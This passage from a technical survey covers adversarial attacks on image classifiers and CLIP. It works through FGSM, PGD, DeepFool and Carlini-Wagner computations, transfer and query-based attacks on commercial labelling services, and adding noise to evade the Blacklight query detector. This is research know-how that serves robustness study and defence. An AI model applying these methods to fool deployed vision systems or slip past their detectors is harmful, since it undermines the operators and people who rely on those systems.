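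Veerabadran and colleagues, who include most of the earlier team, removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 grey levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, side by side. One version was perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others, so someone who always picked the more distorted version would do no better than chance overall.

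People chose the version that the networks favoured 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. At 2 grey levels they chose it 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect (d = 0.18), whereas a network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose the same version as those networks 85.3% of the time. When participants were asked to name a single altered picture, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 levels. The perturbations thus contain some information that people can use, but it rarely overrides what the picture shows.

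Earlier work on this question was more contested. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could anticipate a network's wrong labels for many kinds of picture, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak, varied between people and pictures, and fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answer options. They attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This criticism applies less to the experiment with paired pictures, because both versions show the same scene and the correct choice depends on the question.

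### Changes outside the usual budgets

An attacker who only needs the picture to keep its meaning can make many changes that an Lp budget excludes, such as a small rotation. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that networks trained against L∞ perturbations still fail under small rotations and shifts.

Some attacks change a picture's colours. One converts the picture to hue, saturation and brightness and shifts only the first two. The outlines stay the same, so a person can still recognise the object even when its colour is odd. A later attack, ColorFool, keeps certain kinds of object within a range of colours that look natural for them. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) nonetheless describes the results of both as unrealistic and easy to notice, and the noise from ordinary Lp attacks as obvious too. These colour attacks mainly preserve the picture's meaning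 rather than hide the change.

Other researchers shape the noise to suit the picture. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad shading to fine grain, and adversarial noise often has a different mix of these from the photograph it is added to. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes IFAP, a method by Yoshida and Okuda that computes a perturbation from the network's gradients and then reshapes it to follow the picture's mix of frequencies. In their tests, the noise matched the picture's texture better than noise from existing methods, survived JPEG compression and blurring better, and still fooled a range of networks. Their evidence that it looks more natural consists of similarity scores, including one they designed to compare the frequency profiles of noise and picture, and viewers' judgements would be a stronger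 test.

### Must a real attacker hide the change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. One of the co-authors, Goodfellow, had himself used small L∞ budgets in his 2014 paper. The paper classifies attackers by what they start from and what they must preserve.

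| Kind of input | Starting point | What the attacker must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Given to the attacker | No visible difference from the original |
| Content-preserving | Given to the attacker | The same content, such as a particular person |
| Non-suspicious | Attacker's choice | The appearance of a real input |
| Content-constrained | Attacker's choice | A kind of content, such as any cat |
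| Unconstrained | Attacker's choice | Nothing |

A small Lp budget is a stand-in for the first row, and Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who claims a security purpose to name a real situation that fits the rules they study. Their example of a common attack belongs in the second row. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast, and the audience can see the change but does not mind it.

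Stealth is useful when someone who might intervene is watching. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a person in disguise at an airport, whom staff can stop if they notice the disguise. Some scenarios that seem to need stealth require it only under extra assumptions. Gilmer and colleagues consider hidden commands to a voice assistant, which need to sound innocent only if somebody is listening and the device does not announce what it is about to do.

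In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) extended the criticism from small perturbation budgets to the attack methods themselves. They brought together researchers from industry and universities and could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) offers some reasons. An attacker usually has to get past a whole system, of which the deployed model is only one part, and outsiders seldom have access to the model's weights.

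Reports of real incidents also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, which shows that an attack is possible but not that anyone would have a motive for it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

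The more recent evidence concerns software that detects intrusions into computer networks, not image classifiers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, and relays the view that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. The absence of recorded cases is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because image classifiers face different attackers and someone who evades a filter has little reason to report it.

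Small budgets are useful in research however attackers behave. Gilmer and colleagues criticise work with a security motive but exempt studies that use perturbations for other purposes, such as examining how well a network generalises. In those studies, if the budget is too small for any permitted change to alter the true class, every changed prediction is an error, and a tester can search for the worst case without asking people to label each altered picture. A rule such as "the content must stay the same" is closer to real attacks but much harder to check automatically.

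The human studies support that assumption at the usual budgets, within limits. Veerabadran and colleagues found few labelling mistakes at 16 grey levels, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but their pictures were at least 256 pixels wide. Sharif and colleagues found that an attack of about 25 levels, designed to fool only the network, lowered people's accuracy on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel pictures from 91% to 79%. The budget therefore can't be raised as far on small pictures before people's accuracy drops.

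A small-budget test is more informative when a network fails it than when it passes. A network that fails against perturbations of up to 8/255 will also fail against an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content, because that attacker can use the same perturbations. This assumes the attacker knows as much about the network as the tester did. However, a network that withstands every perturbation within that budget may still misclassify the same picture after a slight rotation.

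## How is the perturbation computed?

A white-box attacker computes the perturbation from gradients of the score or the loss. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the gradient is the same for every image, and the attacker can calculate the best perturbation exactly with simple arithmetic. A deep network's gradient changes with the image, so attacks have to approximate the best perturbation, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

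### A linear score worked in full

Take an image of three values, x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), and a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5). Its score is w · x = 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B, so the attacker has to lower the score by slightly more than 0.7.

Under an L∞ budget, each value can change by up to a, so the attacker lowers the score most by changing all three by the full amount. The attacker moves each value against the sign of its weight, lowering the first and third and raising the second. The score then falls by (2 + 1 + 0.5) · a = 3.5a and reaches the boundary at a = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. The altered image is (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), with a score of 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0. Of the eight ways to move all three values up or down by 0.2, only this one reaches the boundary.

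The smallest L2 perturbation changes each value in proportion to its weight. Its length is 0.7/‖w‖₂ = 0.7/2.291 = 0.306, and the perturbation is −(0.7/5.25) · w, or about (−0.267, 0.133, −0.067). Under the L1 norm, a unit of change has the most effect on the value with the largest weight, so the smallest perturbation lowers the first value by 0.7/2 = 0.35 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Perturbation | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
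|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | **0.2** | 0.346 | 0.6 |
| (−0.267, 0.133, −0.067) | 0.267 | **0.306** | 0.467 |
| (−0.35, 0, 0) | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.35** |

Each perturbation is the smallest by one measure but not by the other two, so an attack has to be chosen for the measure used in the threat model. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the L2 and L∞ solutions as cases of one formula. The smallest L2 size is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector w, and the smallest L∞ size is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

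For a linear classifier, the same arithmetic can also prove that no attack exists within a given budget. A perturbation with an L∞ norm of at most 0.1 lowers the score by at most 0.35, so every permitted change leaves this image in class A.

### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest L2 change that makes a deep network choose a target class t. The condition f(x + δ) = t is hard for an optimiser to work with, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and gives no hint of which direction leads to t. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a term that changes smoothly:

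minimise c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The second term is the loss the network would have if t were the correct class, and it falls as the network assigns a higher probability to t. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is too large, the change is too small to switch the class, while a c that is too small switches the class with a larger change than necessary.

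The attack first fixes a value of c and solves the problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. It uses a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel value within its limits. The attack then checks the predicted class, adjusts c and solves again. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the adjustment of c as a bisection or similar one-dimensional search for the closest adversarial example. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, and the optimiser may settle in one that isn't the deepest.

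The method finds small perturbations but is slow. When Moosavi-Dezfooli's group ran it on a 2015 laptop, it took more than 4 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for one of their CIFAR-10 networks.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues gave up the search for the smallest change and asked what a single gradient could do within a fixed L∞ budget. Over a short distance the loss changes by about ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ, which is a weighted sum of the pixel changes. The linear example solves this problem, with the gradient in place of the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

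x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The attacker runs the image through the network once, backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss, moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the valid range. Under an L2 budget, the corresponding step is ε · ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₂.

For a linear two-class classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

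The best-known demonstration of the method is a photograph of a panda. After one gradient-sign step, too faint to notice, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon. The 2014 paper also reported error rates over whole test sets:

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
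| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A shallow softmax classifier has no hidden layers, and a maxout network has units that each output the largest of several weighted sums. The deep networks made fewer errors than the shallow classifier but were more confident. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly, so that many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

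These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The MNIST budget of 0.25 allows each pixel to change by up to 64 grey levels, and the figures come only from a single-step attack. The maxout network still classified 10.6% of the altered digits correctly, and a better attack with the same budget might have caused errors on some of those. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group found that on some datasets FGSM never reached 100% error, however large they made ε.

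### Projected gradient descent

The gradient at x describes how the loss changes near x, but FGSM uses it to take one large step. Suppose only one pixel value matters and the correct class leads by a margin of 0.02 − δ + 10δ², where δ is the change to that value. The budget is ε = 0.1. At first the margin falls as δ grows, so FGSM moves straight to δ = 0.1, where the margin is back at 0.02 and the attack fails. An attack that takes steps of 0.025 reduces the margin to about 0.001 after the first step and to −0.005 after the second, at δ = 0.05, which changes the predicted class.

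An attack with many small steps recomputes the gradient after each one. Carlini and Wagner credit the first such refinement of FGSM to Kurakin and colleagues. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, calls it the basic iterative method and mostly uses a step size of 0.15ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, usually adds a random starting point. Its update is

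xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and P is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with settings that are typical of current practice:

1. Add a random change between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
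2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by 0.25ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. Any value more than ε from the original goes back to exactly ε away.
4. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken 20 steps.
6. Restart from other random points, for three runs in all, and keep the most damaging result for each image.

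With a budget of 0.1, for example, the projection moves a value that began at 0.50 and has reached 0.62 back to 0.60. Twenty steps of 0.25ε add up to 5ε, and crossing the whole permitted range takes only 2ε, so the attack can reverse direction. In Durgule's tests, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. Under an L2 budget, if δ is longer than ε, the projection shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

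One-step and multi-step attacks do about equally well when the budget ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small MNIST network's accuracy fell from 98.63% on clean images to 97.67% under one-step FGSM and 97.58% under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.02. At larger budgets, accuracy was 84.62% under FGSM at ε = 0.10 and 32.47% under PGD at ε = 0.15. Those two budgets differ, but the paper reports that the gap at equal budgets was widest in the middle and upper part of the range.

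In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81.48% on clean images to 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. Both attacks used a budget of ε = 0.1, more than six times the usual one for ImageNet.

Iteration also matters for networks trained to resist attack, where a weak test can make a defence look better than it is. Mądry and colleagues measured their own defended networks with several attacks:

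| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Evaluating the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. On MNIST, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, and 100 steps from a single start lowered it to 91.8%. Restarts strengthen the attack because an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run.

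PGD tries to maximize a loss that has many local maxima, so it could in principle stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different maxima, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that relied on that gradient would not have found them.

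From this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD will be robust to all such attacks. Their evidence comes from a few images and the two kinds of network they trained. They accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist, though gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

Durgule found that average loss curves looked similar for defended networks with clearly different robust accuracies, so a rising loss alone does not measure how robust a network is. The number of steps before the first wrong prediction distinguished those networks better.

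### DeepFool

FGSM and PGD need a budget in advance, whereas DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary. For a classifier with two classes and a score s(x) that changes sign at the boundary, it treats the score as linear at the current image xₖ and takes the shortest L2 move to the point where that linear approximation equals zero:

δₖ = −s(xₖ) · ∇s(xₖ)/‖∇s(xₖ)‖₂².

This is the L2 solution from the linear example, with the gradient in place of w. DeepFool then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats the step until the predicted class changes. For a linear score, the first step lands exactly on the boundary.

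When the score is curved, the method takes more steps. Suppose an image has one pixel value x, starting at 1, and the score is x² − 0.25, so the boundary is at x = 0.5. The successive values of x are 1, 0.625, 0.5125 and 0.5002, which get closer to the boundary but never cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues met this problem in practice and solved it by multiplying the total change by 1.02. In this example, that moves x to about 0.490, which is past the boundary.

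With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class i as

|sᵢ(xₖ) − s_y(xₖ)| / ‖∇sᵢ(xₖ) − ∇s_y(xₖ)‖₂

and steps toward the closest one. The choice may differ from step to step. An L∞ version divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences and moves every value by the same amount, as in the linear example.

The table compares the three methods on size and time. The size is the average L2 length of the perturbation divided by the L2 length of the image.

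| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | no figure |

DeepFool found perturbations as small as the penalty method's or smaller, in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM is better suited to perturbations measured by L∞ and had to use the same ε for every image, the smallest that caused a 90% error rate. Images near a boundary therefore received much larger changes than they needed. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either, because each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current image, so the distances it finds are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary.

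### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and asked which loss works best in it. They chose one that compares class scores before the softmax. For a target class t it is

g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ sᵢ(x′) − sₜ(x′), −κ),

and the L2 attack is

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ).

The first part of g is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, so it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, g then stops decreasing, and further optimization can make δ smaller. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation.

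Scores work better than probabilities because, when a network is confident, softmax turns large changes in score into tiny changes in probability. Suppose two classes have scores of 10 and 0. The second has a probability of about 0.00005. Raising its score by 1 closes a tenth of the gap but raises its probability by only 0.00008, so a loss based on that probability gives the attack almost no gradient. Near the boundary, the same rise in score changes the probability much more, so no single value of c works well both there and where the attack starts. For one loss based on the target's probability, the successful values of c averaged about a million.

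Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases. With randomly chosen targets, the difference in class scores succeeded every time at an average L2 distance of 3.47. The same formula with probabilities in place of scores succeeded in 44% of cases. Cross-entropy, the loss in the original penalty method, also succeeded every time, but at an average distance of 4.35.

Carlini and Wagner also write each altered pixel value as ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) and search over vᵢ. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever vᵢ is. If software instead clips a value that has gone past 1, small changes to that value no longer affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction for bringing the value back.

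The constant c multiplies the loss here, so a larger c gives more weight to changing the class. The attack searches for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each case and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, for each value. Each case therefore took 200,000 steps, compared with 60 for Durgule's three runs of PGD. However, the search usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps per value.

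A perturbation can be so small that it stops working when the image is saved, because saving rounds each pixel value to a whole grey level. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a difference of one grey level.

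The Carlini-Wagner loss can also be used with a fixed perturbation budget. *AGFT* (2026) uses it in PGD, with a fixed step size and a projection back to the L∞ budget after each step. Mądry and colleagues had done much the same earlier, and the loss gave no advantage over cross-entropy on their defended CIFAR-10 network. The network kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

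### Aiming at a chosen class

The penalty method and the Carlini-Wagner attack have a target class built in. FGSM and PGD need two changes. The attacker computes the loss as if the target t were the correct class, and then lowers it instead of raising the loss for the true class. For FGSM this gives

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)),

and PGD repeats the same step with projection. In DeepFool, an attacker could consider only the boundary with t instead of the nearest one, although its designers built it for untargeted attacks.

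The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 distance of 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A targeted result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says how they chose the targets. *AGFT* uses two kinds of target, a random class and the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the unaltered image.

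An attacker can also carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner describe the ordinary untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate version of this search. The full search takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Undefended classifiers today

A modern network without a defence usually has a robust accuracy at or near zero at the standard budgets. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-28-10, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, which includes two improved forms of PGD. Its robust accuracy is also 0.00% at an L2 budget of 0.5, according to the project's PyPI page.

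One step is enough to change the prediction for most images. In tests of a network with the same architecture, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports success rates of 95.08% for FGSM (the one-step method), 99.27% for PGD, and 100% for AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The 100% rates for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are less impressive than they look because both methods can keep enlarging the perturbation until the class changes.

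Vision-language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes, and needs no further training for a new set of classes. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) tested an undefended CLIP with AutoAttack on 15 image collections. Accuracy averaged 2.69% and was 0.00% on ten of the collections, including ImageNet. The highest accuracy was 16.23%, on STL10, which has ten classes.

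Current work on defending CLIP still uses PGD. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses an L∞ budget of 4 grey levels and a step size of one level, with 100 steps against the transformer versions of CLIP and 10 against the ResNet versions.

Such strong attacks are of little use for comparing undefended networks with each other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, found that AutoAttack left nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Its main results therefore use a combination of FGSM and PGD, which leaves larger differences between the models.

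## Does the attack work without the network's weights or outside the image file?

The gradient attacks described so far require the network's weights and direct control of the pixel values. An attacker without the weights, such as someone attacking a commercial service, can compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it also works on the target, or can send the target many test images and use its outputs to find a perturbation. Someone attacking a camera can't set pixel values directly, so the perturbation must still work after being printed and photographed.

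### Transfer between networks

A perturbation transfers when it fools a network other than the surrogate, the network the attacker computed it on. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on six MNIST classifiers. For each one, they computed perturbations just large enough to make it misclassify every training digit, then gave the altered digits to the other five. The table shows the error rates, with the surrogates in the rows and the tested classifiers in the columns. "Light", "moderate" and "heavy" refer to the penalty on large weights.

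| Computed on | Linear, light | Linear, moderate | Linear, heavy | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, moderate | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Linear, heavy | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
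| Two layers of 200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Unaltered digits | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |

The highest rate of transfer, 87.1%, is between two linear classifiers that differ only in their weight penalty, when perturbations computed on the heavily penalised one are applied to the lightly penalised one. In the opposite direction the error rate was 11.7%, barely above the 10% on unaltered digits. The size of the perturbations probably explains much of the difference. Direct attacks required an average distortion of 0.1 on the heavily penalised classifier but only 0.062 on the lightly penalised one, so perturbations computed on the lightly penalised classifier were smaller than those needed to attack the other directly. Size alone is not enough, however, because random noise of 0.1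 left the lightly penalised classifier with an error rate of only 5.0%.

Transfer between the two networks with hidden layers was weaker. Examples computed on the smaller network caused 6.6% error in the larger, and examples computed on the larger caused 20.3% error in the smaller. Neither network made any errors under random noise of 0.1, so even the 6.6% error is a real effect.

All six classifiers had been trained on the same images, which might have given them the same weaknesses. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves and trained two networks on the first half and one on the second. Perturbations of about 0.06, computed on test digits, caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other half, at least twice the rates for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22%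 and 50%, while those for random noise stayed below 3%. A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary of the network it was computed on can easily fail to cross another network's, so an attacker who relies on transfer does better to use the largest perturbation allowed.

### What improves transfer?

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and tested them on 1,000 images. Attacks that take many small steps, which are the strongest against a known network, transferred poorly. The basic iterative method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but it fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on only 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. One-step FGSM fooled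 ResNet-50 much less often but fooled the other two networks more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to overfitting, in which the repeated steps exploit details found only in the network used to compute the perturbations.

Most improvements try to prevent this overfitting. One is momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running total of past gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y)/‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁, followed by a step of α · sign(gₖ₊₁).

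The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Directions that raise the loss at every step build up in the total, while those that keep changing sign cancel out. Another method is input variation, in which the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. A third is to attack multiple surrogates at once by averaging their probabilities, scores or losses, because a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another.

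| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| With momentum and four surrogates | surrogate | surrogate | 32.2% | 65.3% |
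| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The four surrogates in the fifth row are all convolutional networks, but using them together more than doubled the success rate against both transformers. OPS, the strongest method in the comparison, combines many image transformations with random perturbations when it computes the gradient. It fooled the vision transformer on 90.6% of images with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

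Success rates from separate papers are often hard to compare. When Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, several newer methods did worse than older ones that should have been used as their baselines. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9% across the networks tested, compared with 52.7% for the earlier VMI-FGSM.

Targeted attacks transfer less well, because the second network has to make the same mistake as the surrogate. With 300 steps, one method designed for targeted transfer made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class for 100% of images, but the rate was 6.2% for VGG-16 and 0.9% for the vision transformer. The best method in that part of the comparison, which learns which mix of image transformations to use as it runs, reached 80.5% for VGG-16 and 41.5% for the vision transformer.

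### Learning from the network's answers

If the target returns its class scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the scores move. Let eᵢ be the change that raises only the i-th pixel value, by 1. For a small number h,

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ, y) − L(x − h·eᵢ, y)) / 2h.

The attacker can compute the loss from the returned scores, so estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per pixel value, or just over 300,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Practical attacks use far fewer queries by changing many values at once. They can also use a rough estimate, since an L∞ attack needs only the sign of each gradient entry. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SignHunter, a score-based attack, which suggest that the correct signs for the largest 20% to 30% of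 entries are enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Many services return only a label, and small changes to an image usually leave the label as it was. An attacker can still measure the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction v,

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·v) ≠ y,

by bisection, with one query for each halving. The usual attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as the original with heavy noise added, and finds the boundary between the two. It then changes the direction little by little to bring g(v) down until the perturbation is within the budget. The first attack of this kind wandered along the boundary at random, which took a great many queries. Later ones sample points near the boundary to estimate which way it faces.

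Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can restrict the search to patterns that move every value by the same amount, up or down. The attack of Liu and colleagues works in this way:

1. Build a starting pattern of ups and downs by adding noise with the same mix of frequencies as the picture itself. This requires no queries.
2. Search for the smallest strength r at which the pattern changes the label.
3. Reverse the pattern in large groups of pixel values, and keep a reversal if it allows a smaller r.
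4. Repeat with smaller groups until r is within the budget or the queries run out.

The starting pattern saves many queries. On ResNet-50 it reached the boundary at an average L∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise, so the attack began fairly close to the budget of 0.05. That budget is about 13 grey levels, more than three times the usual one for ImageNet. The table gives the share of 200 images on which the new attack and ADBA, the strongest earlier attack, succeeded within a limited number of queries. The CLIP model chose among the classes of ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual settings.

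| Query limit | ResNet-50, ADBA | ResNet-50, new attack | CLIP, ADBA | CLIP, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 92.0% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with photographs from ImageNet. At the same budget of 0.05, they succeeded on 100% of images for Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% for Baidu and 75% for Tencent. Successful attacks took a median of 21 to 23 queries, so they cost little even when the service charges for each query.

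A query attack leaves traces because it sends the target a series of nearly identical pictures. Blacklight, a defence that looks for such series, caught the earlier attacks on 95% to 100% of images when it protected a vision transformer. It caught the new attack on more than three quarters of images, but on none after Liu and colleagues added random noise to each query. With the noise, the attack succeeded on up to 43% of images within 100 queries.

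Transfer attacks avoid this kind of detection because they send the target only the finished image. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, therefore trained a second network to subtract the perturbation before classification. They report that it stopped on average more than 95.1% of transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet. The attackers in that test made their images using other networks and did not adapt them to this defense.

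### One pattern for most images

An attacker can also do all the computing in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes a network's prediction on most images when added to them. Their method starts with v = 0. For each training image whose prediction v does not change, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and projects v back within the budget. It goes through the training set repeatedly until v changes the prediction on a large enough share of the images.

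They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images with an L∞ budget of 10/255 and tested it on 50,000 new ones. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. This differs slightly from an error rate because it also counts changed predictions on images that the network already had wrong.

| Network | Fooling rate on new images |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% |
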